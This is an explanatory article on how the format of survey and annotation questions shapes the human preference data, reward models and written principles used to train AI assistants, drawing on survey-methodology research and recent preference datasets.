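# How Question Format Shapes the Values AI Systems Learn from People

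## How people's answers become training data

Companies that build AI assistants usually find out how people want the assistants to behave by asking them. They recruit annotators, people paid or invited to judge a model's replies, and have them pick the better of two replies, score a reply, approve or reject a general principle, or describe a good reply in their own words. Engineers then use the answers to adjust a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

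Survey researchers have long known that the form of a question changes the answers. People respond differently when asked whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements on television than when asked whether it should "allow" them. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) cites this example as a reason to expect similar effects among people who label data for machine learning, and tests whether those effects carry through to the trained model.

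Take one question of value. Should an assistant give its own opinion when a user raises a contested topic, such as universal basic income (a regular payment from the state to everyone)? A developer could put this to people in at least five forms:

1. A statement to agree or disagree with: "An AI assistant should give its own opinion on contested topics."
2. A reply that argues for a basic income, which the person scores from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent).
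3. Two replies side by side, one arguing for a basic income and one setting out the case for and against. The person chooses the better one.
4. A blank box under the question "What should an assistant do when someone asks for its view on a contested topic?"
5. An interview that starts from the same question and goes on to ask why, and whether the answer would change if the evidence pointed mostly one way.

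The first three are closed questions, which the person answers by choosing from options the designer supplies. The fourth is an open question, which the person answers in their own words. An interview is usually a series of open questions in which the later ones depend on earlier answers.

Some people want the assistant to stay neutral except where the evidence is lopsided. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon et al., 2026) collected criteria for good replies from about 1,000 participants. One criterion for a question about basic income was that the model should "stay neutral unless there is overwhelming evidence", and the people who rated it were on average in favour. Under the agree-or-disagree form, someone with this view has to drop the condition. A score from 1 to 5 mixes the condition with everything else about the reply, including how well it reads. In the side-by-side form, the person will probably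 choose the balanced reply, which leaves the same record as someone who always wants neutrality. In the blank box, they can state the condition if they think of it. The interviewer asks for it directly in the last follow-up, which may also suggest it to someone who had never considered it.

Someone has to sort free-text answers into categories, a step called coding, before they can be counted. Krosnick and Presser (2009), in *Question and Questionnaire Design*, note that this takes a coding scheme, more than one person to apply it, and close agreement between them. They say closed questions are so common in surveys because open answers require this coding, take more interview time, and are difficult to record.

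### Four steps from question to answer

Knowing the steps involved in answering a question helps locate where its format affects the answer. Tourangeau, Bradburn and colleagues describe four steps in *Background Papers*, a set of papers on what surveys and cognitive science could offer each other. The respondent understands the question, recalls whatever is relevant, makes a judgment if the question calls for one, and selects a response. Tourangeau, Rips and Rasinski (2000) later wrote a book on the theory of survey answering, *The psychology of survey response*.

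One example is a survey question about whether the respondent has seen a doctor in the past two weeks. Some people will take that to mean this calendar week and the one before, while others will count back fourteen days. Some will have merged two similar visits into a single memory. Others will remember a visit but have to guess whether it falls within the period. Even someone who understands the period and remembers their visits correctly may leave one out to avoid embarrassment, or be unsure whether a telephone call counts.

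A question about values offers the same openings for error, and the five forms open them to different degrees.

At the first step, understanding, people can interpret the agree-or-disagree statement differently. One reader might take "its own opinion on contested topics" to mean a chatbot endorsing a political party, while another might think of a chatbot confirming that vaccines work. Showing two concrete replies removes that ambiguity but narrows the question to basic income. Answers on a rating scale depend on how people interpret the word that names the quality. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that "helpful" can mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to a second and actionable to a third. Asking each annotator twice would not expose the problem, since each may be consistently rating a different quality.

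Recall matters for opinions because people seldom have one ready to report. According to Schwarz, in *Measurement*, they usually form one on the spot from whatever information is accessible at that moment. An earlier question can supply that information. For example, fewer Americans say that a married woman who wants no more children should be able to obtain a legal abortion if the interviewer has just asked about a serious defect in the baby. In a side-by-side comparison, the replies supply much of the information. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) used mouse movements to track what annotators read. They found that annotators re-read a reply in roughly half of all trials, most often the one they ended up choosing, and rarely went back to the user's prompt. An open-ended question with a blank answer box supplies little beyond its own wording, so a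 consideration that the person cares about but does not think of goes unrecorded. In an interview, a follow-up question prompts the person to search their memory again.

The third step is judging. Researchers call a preference "constructed" when the person forms it while answering, from whatever the question has brought to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a classic finding from decision research in which people prefer A to B in a direct choice but score B higher on a numerical scale. Annotators rate a reply against a standard in their heads, whereas in a comparison they judge it against the other reply. The answer options can also affect the judgment. Schwarz reports an experiment in which 37.5 percent of German respondents said they watched television for more than two and a half hours a day when the options ran from "up to 2 1/2 hours" to "more than 4 hours", but only 16.2 percent said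 so when the options ran from "up to 1/2 an hour" to "more than 2 1/2 hours". Respondents apparently assumed that the middle of the scale was typical and placed themselves accordingly.

The last step is fitting the judgment to the response format. Krosnick and Presser describe this as matching, in which a person thinks "I like it a lot" and looks for the nearest point on the scale. People whose judgment lies near the border between two points are the most likely to choose differently a month later. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports results that fit this pattern. Participants compared two replies on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", and ten of them repeated their judgments three days later. They favoured the same reply in 68 percent of 75 comparisons. The figure was 73.9 percent where the first answer had been "much better" and 58.6 percent where it had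 been "slightly better", although with so few comparisons the difference could be chance. Agree-or-disagree items are also open to acquiescence at this step, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. Open questions have no options to match, but the person must compose an answer and, in an interview, say it to someone.

The four steps are an idealisation. Tourangeau and colleagues already recognised that a respondent may settle on an answer before the interviewer has finished the question. Many people also save effort by giving an answer that is good enough, which survey researchers call satisficing. In *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, Tourangeau (2018) found the model still productive but acknowledged that it had neglected motivation and the social side of being questioned.

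PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023, collected answers from the same people in several formats. Participants marked on scales from 0 to 100 how important it was to them that an AI be factual, creative, safe and so on. They then talked with chatbots, rated up to four replies to their opening message from 1 to 100, and wrote comments. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 1,396 of these people and 29,347 rated replies. Participants who ranked an attribute high in the survey tended to favour models that other participants perceived as strong on it, but they did not favour replies that scored higher on a measure of the attribute computed from the text. Length, formatting and refusal language, which the survey had not asked about, were at least as strongly associated with the ratings as those computed measures. The written comments were more consistent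 with the ratings, at least on length, as people who had asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings. This comparison does not isolate the effect of format, since the survey asked about AI in general and the ratings concerned specific replies. Still, a developer with only the importance scores would have formed a different picture of these people from one with only the ratings.

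### The first route: comparisons train a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known way to use people's answers to shape a model's behaviour. Lambert's (2026) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. First, developers train a language model that can respond to users' questions. Next, they collect human judgments of replies and use them to train a second model, the reward model, to score any reply. Finally, the language model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely.

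*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists many forms these judgments can take, including comparisons, rankings, numerical scores, corrections and natural language. Developers of language models commonly use relative judgments. The simplest is the pairwise comparison, a closed question about which of two responses is better. Developers can also make pairs from ratings by matching the highest-rated response to a prompt with a lower-rated one. The responses that an annotator chooses among, ranks or rates are called the candidate set.

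A collection of such judgments is a preference dataset. To learn from it, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that links scores to choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The left side is the probability that an annotator picks reply A over reply B. On the right, r_A and r_B are the scores the reward model gives A and B as answers to the prompt, and exp raises the constant e, about 2.718, to the power in the brackets. If the scores are equal, the probability is one half. It rises to about 0.73 if A scores one point more than B, and to about 0.88 if A scores two points more. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it.

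The reward model's scores predict annotators' choices poorly at first, and training improves them. For each comparison, the model receives a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the annotator's choice. If it scores A two points above B, the penalty is about 0.13 when the annotator chose A and about 2.13 when the annotator chose B. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower the average penalty over the whole dataset.

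Suppose 100 annotators compare the partisan reply about basic income with the balanced one, and 60 choose the balanced one. The best-fitting difference between the two scores is the natural logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.41 in favour of the balanced reply. Because the reward model gives each reply a single score, the other 40 choices only make this difference smaller. The next stage of training then favours the balanced reply for everyone, including users who would have preferred the partisan one.

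Much of the information in people's answers is lost before the formula is applied. Some interfaces let annotators rate how much better one reply is, and early work at Anthropic used an eight-point scale for this, but the developers reduced the answers to a choice of A or B when they trained the reward model. Lambert also warns that the "chosen" reply may not be correct, only better than the alternatives shown. If both replies take sides on basic income, an annotator who wants neutrality can at most mark a tie, and only if the interface offers one.

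According to Ghafouri and colleagues, the procedure assumes that the annotator has a preference, that the task captures it, and that combining annotators' answers recovers the true signal when they disagree. They accept these assumptions as a fair approximation where one reply is clearly better than the other. They doubt them for abstract and value-laden judgments, which surely include whether an assistant should have opinions.

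### The second route: answers become written rules

Answers can also reach a model as sentences. In Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced, developers start from a list of written principles called the constitution. A language model criticises and revises its own replies using those principles, and the developers train on the revised versions. A model also picks, from pairs of replies, the one that better fits a principle. Developers use those picks to train a reward model, just as they would use human comparisons, so written principles can also end up as comparison data.

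Either staff or members of the public can write the principles a model is trained on. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes what its researchers believed was the first language model trained on principles drawn from public input. The model showed less bias on nine social dimensions than one trained on a developer's own principles, and did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the matter positively instead of refusing.

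Rubric items are more specific. Each is a written criterion for what a response should do or avoid, often for a single prompt. On whether basic income would help the US economy, CoVal has one item for presenting arguments on both sides and another for taking a clear, one-sided stance. On average, participants favoured the first and opposed the second. A language model can then check a new reply against each item and add up the results, which can be used to grade a finished model or as the reward in training. Hitzig and colleagues used their items for grading.

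Using a language model to judge replies is attractive partly because it costs less. Lambert puts the price of one human preference judgment in 2026 at a dollar or more, and that of a judgment by a language model at less than a cent. Once people's answers are in text form, a model can apply them to millions of replies that no person will read.

Someone must first turn the answers into text that generalises. As with the coding of survey answers, this means another party decides what the respondents meant. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes one attempt. About 1,000 people ranked four replies to each prompt, explained their choices, scored ready-made rubric items and wrote their own. OpenAI then looked for changes to its Model Spec, the document that states how its models should behave. In one procedure, a reasoning model searched for patterns of disagreement between the participants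 and the Spec and proposed amendments. In another, a researcher read the material and proposed amendments. The researcher inferred from one conversation that people would want the model to attend to indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated procedure missed. After internal review, OpenAI added only some of the proposals to the Spec. It acknowledges that it did not ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

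When people's answers become written rules, an unusual view can be kept intact as a sentence, which a pairwise choice never allows, but it is lost if whoever drafts the rules leaves it out.

### Format and sampling

People who object that an AI system has learned the wrong values often mean that its developers sampled the wrong people. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 44 papers that surveyed the public about AI. It found that 14 claimed representative samples, but with no consistent idea of what "representative" meant. OpenAI acknowledges that its own sample was limited to people who could read English.

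Question format is a separate issue from sampling. Even with a perfect sample of the world's population, a survey that offered only "agree" and "disagree" would lose the condition in "neutral unless the evidence is overwhelming." OpenAI's study also had a limit of this kind. Its staff selected the prompts in advance, and each prompt came with four candidate replies, of which three were written to cover different realistic opinions and one came from the model GPT-4o.

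The two cannot be fully separated, because a format may affect some people more than others. In the abortion example, changing the order of the questions shifted younger respondents' answers by 19.5 percentage points but did not affect the answers of people aged 65 and over. Schwarz attributes the difference to working memory, arguing that older people were less likely to still have the earlier question in mind. As a result, the survey shows support for abortion falling with age when the questions are asked in one order, and no difference between the generations when they are asked in the other.

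## Fixed answer lists and what they leave out

In 1979 the survey researchers Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser published a split-ballot experiment on what people want from a job. In a split-ballot experiment, researchers put different versions of a question to comparable groups, so a large difference in the answers must come from the question. The open version asked, "What would you most prefer in a job?" The closed version showed respondents a card with five options: high income, no danger of being fired, short working hours, chances for advancement, and work that is important and gives a feeling of accomplishment.

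Kalton and Schuman (1982) report in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* that only 1 percent of answers from people shown the card fell outside its five options, compared with nearly 60 percent of answers to the open version. Without the card, 17.0 percent of people mentioned satisfaction or liking the job, 15.4 percent pleasant or enjoyable work, and 14.9 percent working conditions. Of the people who saw the card, 17.2 percent chose advancement, whereas only 1.8 percent of the others mentioned promotion. The percentages for pay and for job security were almost the same in both versions.

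The result for accomplishment is harder to interpret. Of the people shown the card, 59.1 percent chose it, while coders put only 21.3 percent of the open answers into the nearest category, "stimulating work". But accomplishment is also the closest option on the card for someone who simply wants to enjoy the job. Adding the open answers about satisfaction and pleasant work to those about stimulating work gives 53.7 percent, close to the card's figure. So the list may have changed few of these people's minds while merging three kinds of answer into one. A researcher who saw only the closed results would have concluded that most people want important work, when many of them may have wanted work they liked.

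Differences between groups also depended on the version. Men were more likely than women to value pay and advancement in the closed version, but not in the open one. In two later experiments with a revised list, the share choosing job security fell as education rose, again only in the closed version. This is a problem for survey analysts, who often distrust the raw percentages from opinion questions but assume that comparisons between groups will hold when the format changes.

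### What a list does to the answers

The most obvious effect of a list is that people seldom report what it leaves out. A list also reminds them of things they would not have thought of. Intropsych, an online psychology textbook, gives an example from Schuman and Presser's 1981 book. Asked what children most need to prepare them for life, 61.5 percent of people chose "to think for themselves" when it was on the list, but 4.6 percent came up with it unaided. A review in Good Authority, a political science site, cites a similar result from a later book by Schuman. In a 1986 survey, 30 percent of people chose the invention of the computer from a list as the most important event or change of the past 50 years, but 1 percent volunteered it.

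Schuman and Jacqueline Scott tested the effect in 1987, using national problems that people rarely name on their own. Many respondents chose these problems once they appeared on a list. Those choices may still have been sincere, since someone who picks the computer from a list may well believe it is important but not have thought of it when asked an open question. An open question shows what comes to mind, which may or may not be what matters to the person, while a closed question shows which of the listed options the person ranks highest.

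The same thing happens with questions that people have had good reason to think about. After the November 2008 presidential election, pollsters asked Americans which issue had mattered most to their vote. Pew Research Center's *Questionnaire design* compares closed and open versions of the question. When interviewers read out five issues, 58 percent of respondents chose the economy. Without a list, 35 percent named it. Respondents to the closed version could volunteer another issue, but only 8 percent did, while 43 percent of those who answered the open version named something not among the five. Anyone who saw only the closed results would have thought that five issues explained nearly every vote.

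A list also shows people what kinds of answers count. When Schuman and Presser asked about the most important problem facing the nation, far fewer people named crime and violence in the open version than chose it in the closed one. Krosnick and Presser suggest that people answering the open version thought of crime as a local problem, so they did not consider it. Here the list arguably improved the question by showing everyone that crime counted.

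The wording of an option also matters. In January 2002 Pew asked half of a sample whether President Bush should focus on domestic or foreign policy, and 52 percent chose domestic policy while 34 percent chose foreign policy. When the second option was "the war on terrorism" instead, 33 percent chose domestic policy and 52 percent chose the war on terrorism. The war on terrorism was surely part of foreign policy, but respondents did not think of it as readily when given the broader label, or perhaps they thought of other things as well.

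If designers remove an answer option, the people who would have chosen it must respond in some other way. Good Authority compares two polls about the arrest of the Harvard professor Henry Louis Gates by a police officer, James Crowley. In the poll that offered "both are to blame", 29 percent chose it and 11 percent blamed Crowley. In the poll that did not offer it, 10 percent still said both, and 25 percent blamed Crowley. These were separate polls rather than two halves of one sample, so other differences between them may have contributed, but split-ballot experiments on middle options show something similar. Kalton and Schuman describe one series in which offering a neutral option raised the share of neutral answers by 10 to 20 percentage points, and another in which the increase was 15 to 49 points. In the first series, the extra neutral answers came proportionately from both sides, so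 the balance between supporters and opponents stayed the same. In the second, the balance shifted in two of three experiments.

Krosnick and Presser conclude that adding "other" to a list generally does not make up for missing options, because people tend to choose only from the options that the designers spelled out. Schuman, quoted by Good Authority, explains that respondents "feel enormously constrained to stay within the framework of the survey question", even when the interviewer encourages them to offer a substitute. Omitting something that many people would have named can even change how the remaining options rank. Unusual views are the most likely to be missed, because the designers are unlikely to list them and the few people who hold them are unlikely to volunteer them.

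### When a language model writes the options

A pairwise comparison is a closed question with two answer options. Survey designers choose the options deliberately, but in most preference datasets a language model writes them, and the developers choose only the model and its settings. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that survey researchers have studied for decades how the choice of options affects the results, while people who build preference datasets have largely ignored this effect.

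Their example is the prompt "I'm struggling with a loss." Some users would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would like a secular one. Suppose that among 100 annotators, 30 want a religious reply and 70 want a secular one. The model writes two secular replies. Reply A offers comfort, and reply B suggests practical steps. Of the 70 who want a secular reply, 42 choose A and 28 choose B.

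The remaining 30 must also choose. If they split evenly, A wins by 57 to 43, and under the Bradley-Terry model the best-fitting difference between the two scores is the natural logarithm of 57/43, or about 0.28. With only the 70 secular annotators, who favored A by 42 to 28, the difference would have been about 0.41. The reward model therefore learns a slightly weaker general preference for A, which is not what the 30 were trying to express. If all 30 instead choose A because its warmth is closer to what they wanted, A wins by 72 to 28 and the difference grows to about 0.94, as if the 30 firmly supported A.

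Neither result contains any information about a religious reply, C. Since no annotator compared C with anything, the training penalty is the same whatever score C receives. The reward model will still score C, but the score will depend on what C happens to share with replies that annotators did compare, such as its length or tone. Recruiting a million annotators in the same proportions would only make the estimated difference between A and B more precise.

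Suppose now that the candidate set contains all three replies and that the 30 choose C. Developers can turn each choice into pairs by matching the chosen reply with each rejected one, as Zhang and colleagues do in one of their experiments. A then beats C in 42 pairs and loses in 30, while C beats B in 30 and loses in 28. The best-fitting scores put A about 0.34 above C, and C about 0.07 above B. The 30 people's preference for C, which was missing from the earlier data, is now enough to rank C above B, one of the secular replies. A still scores highest, so training would still push the language model towards A's style for everyone. But developers who want to serve the two groups differently can now use the data to do so, if they recorded who chose which reply.

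### How people's choices compare with models' replies

The missing reply would matter little if language models produced a wide range of replies anyway. Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, tested whether models do this in the study behind Community Alignment, a preference dataset first described in July 2025. They measured replies on two dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion, family ties and deference to authority, to secular-rational values, such as reason and individual autonomy. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress diversity, tolerance and a say in decisions.

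The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples of 3,000 people each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, for a total of 15,000. Each person saw 20 prompts from a pool of 60 everyday requests, such as "Who were the Normans?" and "Help me talk to my mom", and chose among four replies to each. For about 70 percent of the prompts, the replies varied along one of the two dimensions. The researchers had selected three of the replies by hand, one from each end of a dimension and one balanced. The fourth was the ordinary reply of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta. A secular-rational or self-expressive reply counted as 1, a balanced one as 0.5, and a traditional or survival-oriented one as 0. Each person's score on a dimension was the average over their choices.

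People's scores centred on "balanced" but varied widely in all five countries. The countries had similar scores, so most of the disagreement was between people in the same country. The researchers think this may be because the prompts covered everyday, mostly non-political topics.

They then gave the same prompts to 21 language models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama from 2024 and early 2025. Another model, GPT-4o, judged which side of the balanced reply shown to people each model's reply fell on. On the hand-selected replies, GPT-4o agreed with the researchers' labels in 80 to 91 percent of cases, depending on the language and the dimension. In English, nearly every model leaned towards both secular-rational and self-expression values. Only 41 percent of people scored at least as high as the lowest model score on each of the two dimensions. The models leaned the same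 way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, and in Hindi some of them moved towards traditional and survival values.

The main analysis leaves out every case in which a person chose the ordinary Llama reply, so the 41 percent figure cannot mean that 59 percent of people disliked what the models wrote. That reply accounted for 61 percent of choices in the United States, 53 percent in Italy, 51 in France, 45 in Brazil and 35 in India. Zhang and colleagues left it out because it usually expressed secular-rational or self-expression values, so including it gave one end of the dimension two of the four places on the list. When those choices are included, the scores tilt towards self-expression, although a sizeable part of the population in each country stays on the survival side, and scores between traditional and secular-rational remain balanced.

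Leaving those choices out also makes each person's score less certain. If the prompts were split about evenly between the two dimensions, the average American would have made only about three scored choices on each. With so few choices, people with the same tastes can get different scores by chance, while the models' scores average over the whole pool of prompts. This probably explains part of why people's scores vary more than the models' scores.

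The most important finding for preference datasets is that the replies annotators choose from often leave out some values. Without using people's scores, Zhang and colleagues checked sets of four replies that a model wrote in the usual way. Averaged across models, only 15 percent of the sets contained a traditional reply, and 30 percent contained a survival-oriented one. In the other sets, an annotator who wanted such a reply had no way to express that preference.

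### Why more samples do not fill the gap

Developers usually produce a candidate set by running the model several times on the same prompt. Each run is independent, and the replies differ only because the model chooses its words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is.

Independent runs are an inefficient way to obtain a rare kind of reply. If a model writes a traditional reply with probability p, the chance that a set of n replies contains at least one is

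1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 4 percent and four replies, this comes to about 15 percent, the average coverage that Zhang and colleagues found. Reaching 60 percent would take 23 replies, more than any annotator will read for every prompt. The calculation is also optimistic because it assumes that p is the same for every prompt. If the model almost never gives a traditional reply to a particular prompt, even 23 attempts would usually fail to produce one.

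The researchers found no consistent relation between temperature and the range of values, so raising the temperature is not a reliable fix. More randomness in word choice can produce different phrasings of the same attitude. When GPT-4o received the message "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" four times, every reply began with "Of course!" and most then asked what was on the user's mind. Sampling from several models does not help much either if they all tend to express the same values.

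The researchers' alternative is negatively correlated sampling, in which the presence of one kind of reply in the set makes another of the same kind less likely. They found that a plain instruction is enough to bring this about:

1. The developers send the model a single request containing the user's prompt and the instruction to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values", with a marker at the start of each.
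2. The model writes the replies one after another in a single text. By the time it starts the second, the first is already part of what it is working from, so it can write something different.
3. A program cuts the text at the markers, and the annotator sees the pieces as separate replies.

For the dataset, the instruction also required each reply to be self-contained and to omit openings such as "From Y perspective", so the annotator compares ordinary answers rather than labelled positions. When asked about procrastination this way, GPT-4o welcomed the break in one reply, offered to talk through the task in another, suggested starting with just five minutes of work in a third, and defended slowing down for its own sake in a fourth.

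Although the instruction does not name any particular value, the share of sets with at least one traditional reply rose from 15 to 60 percent, and the share with a survival-oriented reply rose from 30 to 53 percent. The models could evidently already write such replies but did not do so by default.

### What the wider choice changed in training

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether better candidate sets lead to better-trained models. They took prompts from PRISM and prepared three sets of candidate replies: independent samples from Llama 3.3 70B, negatively correlated samples from the same model, and the original PRISM replies from 21 models. GPT-4o simulated an annotator who always prefers one value, for example the traditional one, and picked the winner in each set. The researchers trained two Llama models on these choices by four different methods. GPT-4o then compared each trained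 model's replies to new prompts with those of the original model, with a score of 50 percent meaning that training had made no difference.

The table shows results for the smaller Llama model after two stages of training. The researchers first trained it to imitate the winning replies, then applied direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model directly on pairs of chosen and rejected replies, without a separate reward model.

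| Value that the simulated annotator preferred | One model, independent samples | 21 models, independent samples | One model, negatively correlated samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

Training on independent samples from one model did not help someone with traditional values, and using 21 models helped only slightly. The gains for secular-rational and self-expression values are more surprising, because the models already leaned that way. The likely reason is that a choice is informative only when the options differ. If all four replies are equally secular, picking one doesn't show how the annotator feels about secular replies.

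Negatively correlated sampling gave the best result in 31 of the 32 combinations of value, method and model. The exception was the combination of survival values, the smaller model and the simplest method, in which the researchers put ten past choices into the prompt and did not change the model itself. The model did not move towards survival values with any set of candidates, and the result was 43 percent with the negatively correlated ones, against 49 percent with the replies from 21 models.

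This experiment isolates the effect of the candidate set well, since the prompts and the simulated annotator stay the same throughout. It is weaker evidence about real people, because GPT-4o applied one value to every choice, whereas a person also cares about accuracy, length and much else. Zhang and colleagues regard the failure of the usual method as the stronger finding, since it occurs on two of the broadest known dimensions of human values. Their evidence that the new method works covers only those two dimensions.

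They used the method to collect Community Alignment, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are not in English. Annotators chose among four replies in each round of a conversation. In the first round, three of the replies were negatively correlated and one was ordinary, and in later rounds all four were negatively correlated. The dataset records which annotator made each choice. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so developers can see how opinion divides on a single prompt. PRISM, by contrast, has 27,172 comparisons and one annotator for each prompt.

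Design decisions still limit what the dataset can show. A language model drafted the prompts that many annotators shared, and its instructions excluded politics, physical and mental health, human rights and other subjects. Annotators could raise these subjects only in the prompts they wrote themselves, where the instructions invited them to discuss religion, family or politics. They also needed some English, even to judge replies in Hindi or Portuguese.

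### Lists built from open answers

Most survey researchers would not conclude from the early experiments that lists are a mistake. A defender of lists can answer that the 1979 card was just a bad list. The usual advice is to ask the question openly first, then offer the most common answers as options. But Salganik points out in *Wiki surveys* that the dominance of closed questions is not based on proof that they measure better.

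Schuman and Presser tried this in two further experiments, rebuilding their list of work values from the open answers to the first one. The new list covered 58 percent of the open answers, up from a little over 40 percent, but the open and closed versions of the question still gave different estimates of how many people held the values that appeared in both.

It is less clear whether the remaining gap counts against the list. Opinions can't be checked against an outside record, and Kalton and Schuman acknowledge that split-ballot experiments usually fail to show which version of a question is best. They do report indirect evidence that a well-built closed question sometimes classifies people more accurately than an open one. This is plausible because everyone who answers a closed question has considered the same options, so a difference between two groups is less likely to come from what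 happened to occur to them, and because no coder has to guess what a vague phrase meant. Effortmark's *Book review* (2011) quotes the verdict from Schuman and Presser's 1981 book. They had not found strong support for the superiority of open questions, but thought that giving them up altogether would be a serious mistake, partly because new kinds of answer appear as events change. Schuman (2008), in *Method and Meaning in Polls and Surveys*, still recommended using open questions to build closed ones, and remarked that people often urge this but seldom do it. One obstacle, Krosnick and Presser warn, is that finding all the important options can take such a large pretest that it may be easier to ask the open question.

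The defence works well for a survey in which thousands of people answer the same question, but less well for preference datasets, because every prompt needs its own list. Zhang and colleagues ran an open pretest with about 200 people in each country. Participants judged ten sets of replies, could describe a better reply if none suited them, and wrote their own replies to four more prompts. The researchers coded what people wrote and used it to decide which dimensions of value to study. A language model then wrote the replies for the main survey. To pretest the replies in Community Alignment, they would have needed a separate pretest for each of 1,146 prepared prompts, and nobody can pretest the options for a question an annotator has just typed.

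Negatively correlated sampling replaces that pretest with a model's guesses about what people might want. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, caution that generating many different answers does not guarantee coverage of the positions people actually hold. Zhang and colleagues compare the problem to offering an apple and a banana to someone who wants a mamey, a tropical fruit. A model asked for more variety might add an orange and a pear. Some survey tools let respondents add their own answers to the list. In Community Alignment, annotators explained their choice in writing for 44 percent of comparisons, which let them mention wanting something else. A reward model trained only on the choices would miss these explanations and learn that someone who chose the apple for lack of a mamey likes apples.

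## Agree or disagree, yes or no, and tick-box questions

An agree-or-disagree question states one position, which the respondent accepts or rejects. The format is popular because the same answers fit any topic, so a questionnaire can cover health, abortion and sadness without a new scale for each. But it encourages acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. Some people will agree even with two statements that contradict each other, and the same tendency makes people more likely to answer "yes" or "true".

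In *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options*, Saris, Revilla and colleagues (2010) count more than a hundred studies that found acquiescence. They describe three explanations, each with some evidence, including politeness and deference. Some people dislike friction and think it is rude to disagree. Respondents who see themselves as lower in status may also go along with a statement that seems to be the researcher's own belief.

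The third explanation is low effort. People who check a claim tend to look first for reasons it might be true, so someone who stops early will have found only reasons to agree. A hurried respondent who reads "An AI assistant should give its own opinion on contested topics" may remember an evasive chatbot and agree. The same person may also agree with the opposite statement after remembering a preachy chatbot. Both answers are sincere, but the respondent hasn't weighed one view against the other.

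### What acquiescence does to a percentage

Suppose that a share *a* of respondents agree whatever the statement says, and that everyone else answers truthfully. If *p* is the share of people who hold the view, the observed agreement is

a + (1 − a)p

Suppose 40 percent of people want assistants to give their own opinions, and 10 percent of respondents agree with any statement. Observed agreement is then 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.40, or 46 percent. If the survey instead says that an assistant should not give its own opinion, 60 percent of those who answer truthfully agree, and observed agreement is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.60, or 64 percent. The two figures add up to 110 percent, although nobody can consistently hold both views.

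The excess over 100 percent equals *a*, because the same tenth of respondents agree with both versions. A researcher who shows each version to a random half of the sample can therefore estimate *a* and then calculate *p*. Here, (0.46 − 0.10) / 0.90 gives 0.40 again.

The distortion is greatest for rare views. If only 2 percent of people hold a view, 11.8 percent will say they agree with it, and more than four in five of those who agree do not hold it. An agree-or-disagree question therefore makes an unusual view look more common than it is, whereas a fixed list hides the unusual views it leaves out.

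Acquiescence can also create apparent differences between groups. If 40 percent of each of two groups hold a view, but 5 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second agree regardless of their view, the observed agreement rates will be 43 and 52 percent.

The model assumes that the two statements are exact opposites, but statements about values often aren't. People who want neutrality except where the evidence strongly favors one side may reject both statements. If they make up a tenth of the truthful respondents, the two figures add up to 101 percent, so acquiescence seems almost absent even though it is still 10 percent.

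### How common it is, and among whom

The usual estimate of acquiescence bias is around 10 percent, which Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, takes from a 1999 review by the survey researcher Jon Krosnick. More recently, Hill and Roberts (2023, corrected in 2025), in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, asked people in the United States and China 53 questions about rumours, conspiracies and political facts, each in an original and a reversed version. On all but one question, more people endorsed the original claim when that meant agreeing with it than when it meant disagreeing with the reversed version.

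On one of their questions, about a principle, 80 percent of Americans agreed that presidential candidates should accept the outcome of an election even if they narrowly lose, but only 52 percent disagreed with the statement that candidates need not accept it. The bias was generally larger in the Chinese sample, perhaps because many questions concerned American rumours that respondents there had never heard of. In the United States it was larger among younger people and among those who were very conservative or very liberal.

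The relationship between education and acquiescence is less clear. Survey researchers have reported since 1960 that less educated people acquiesce more, and the 2023 article reported the same pattern. However, the survey company had recorded the education of 14 respondents as −3105, a code for a missing answer, and the analysis treated this as a real number. When Hill and Roberts removed those values, the relationship reversed, and more educated respondents appeared to acquiesce more.

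Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026), in *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, had spotted the error. They repeated the experiment in August 2025 on two online panels. The gap between the two versions of a question, which is *a* in the model above, averaged 14.7 percentage points in the original data. It was 11.7 points among 2,193 people on the original platform, but only 4.9 points among 3,036 people on a panel with better-quality respondents.

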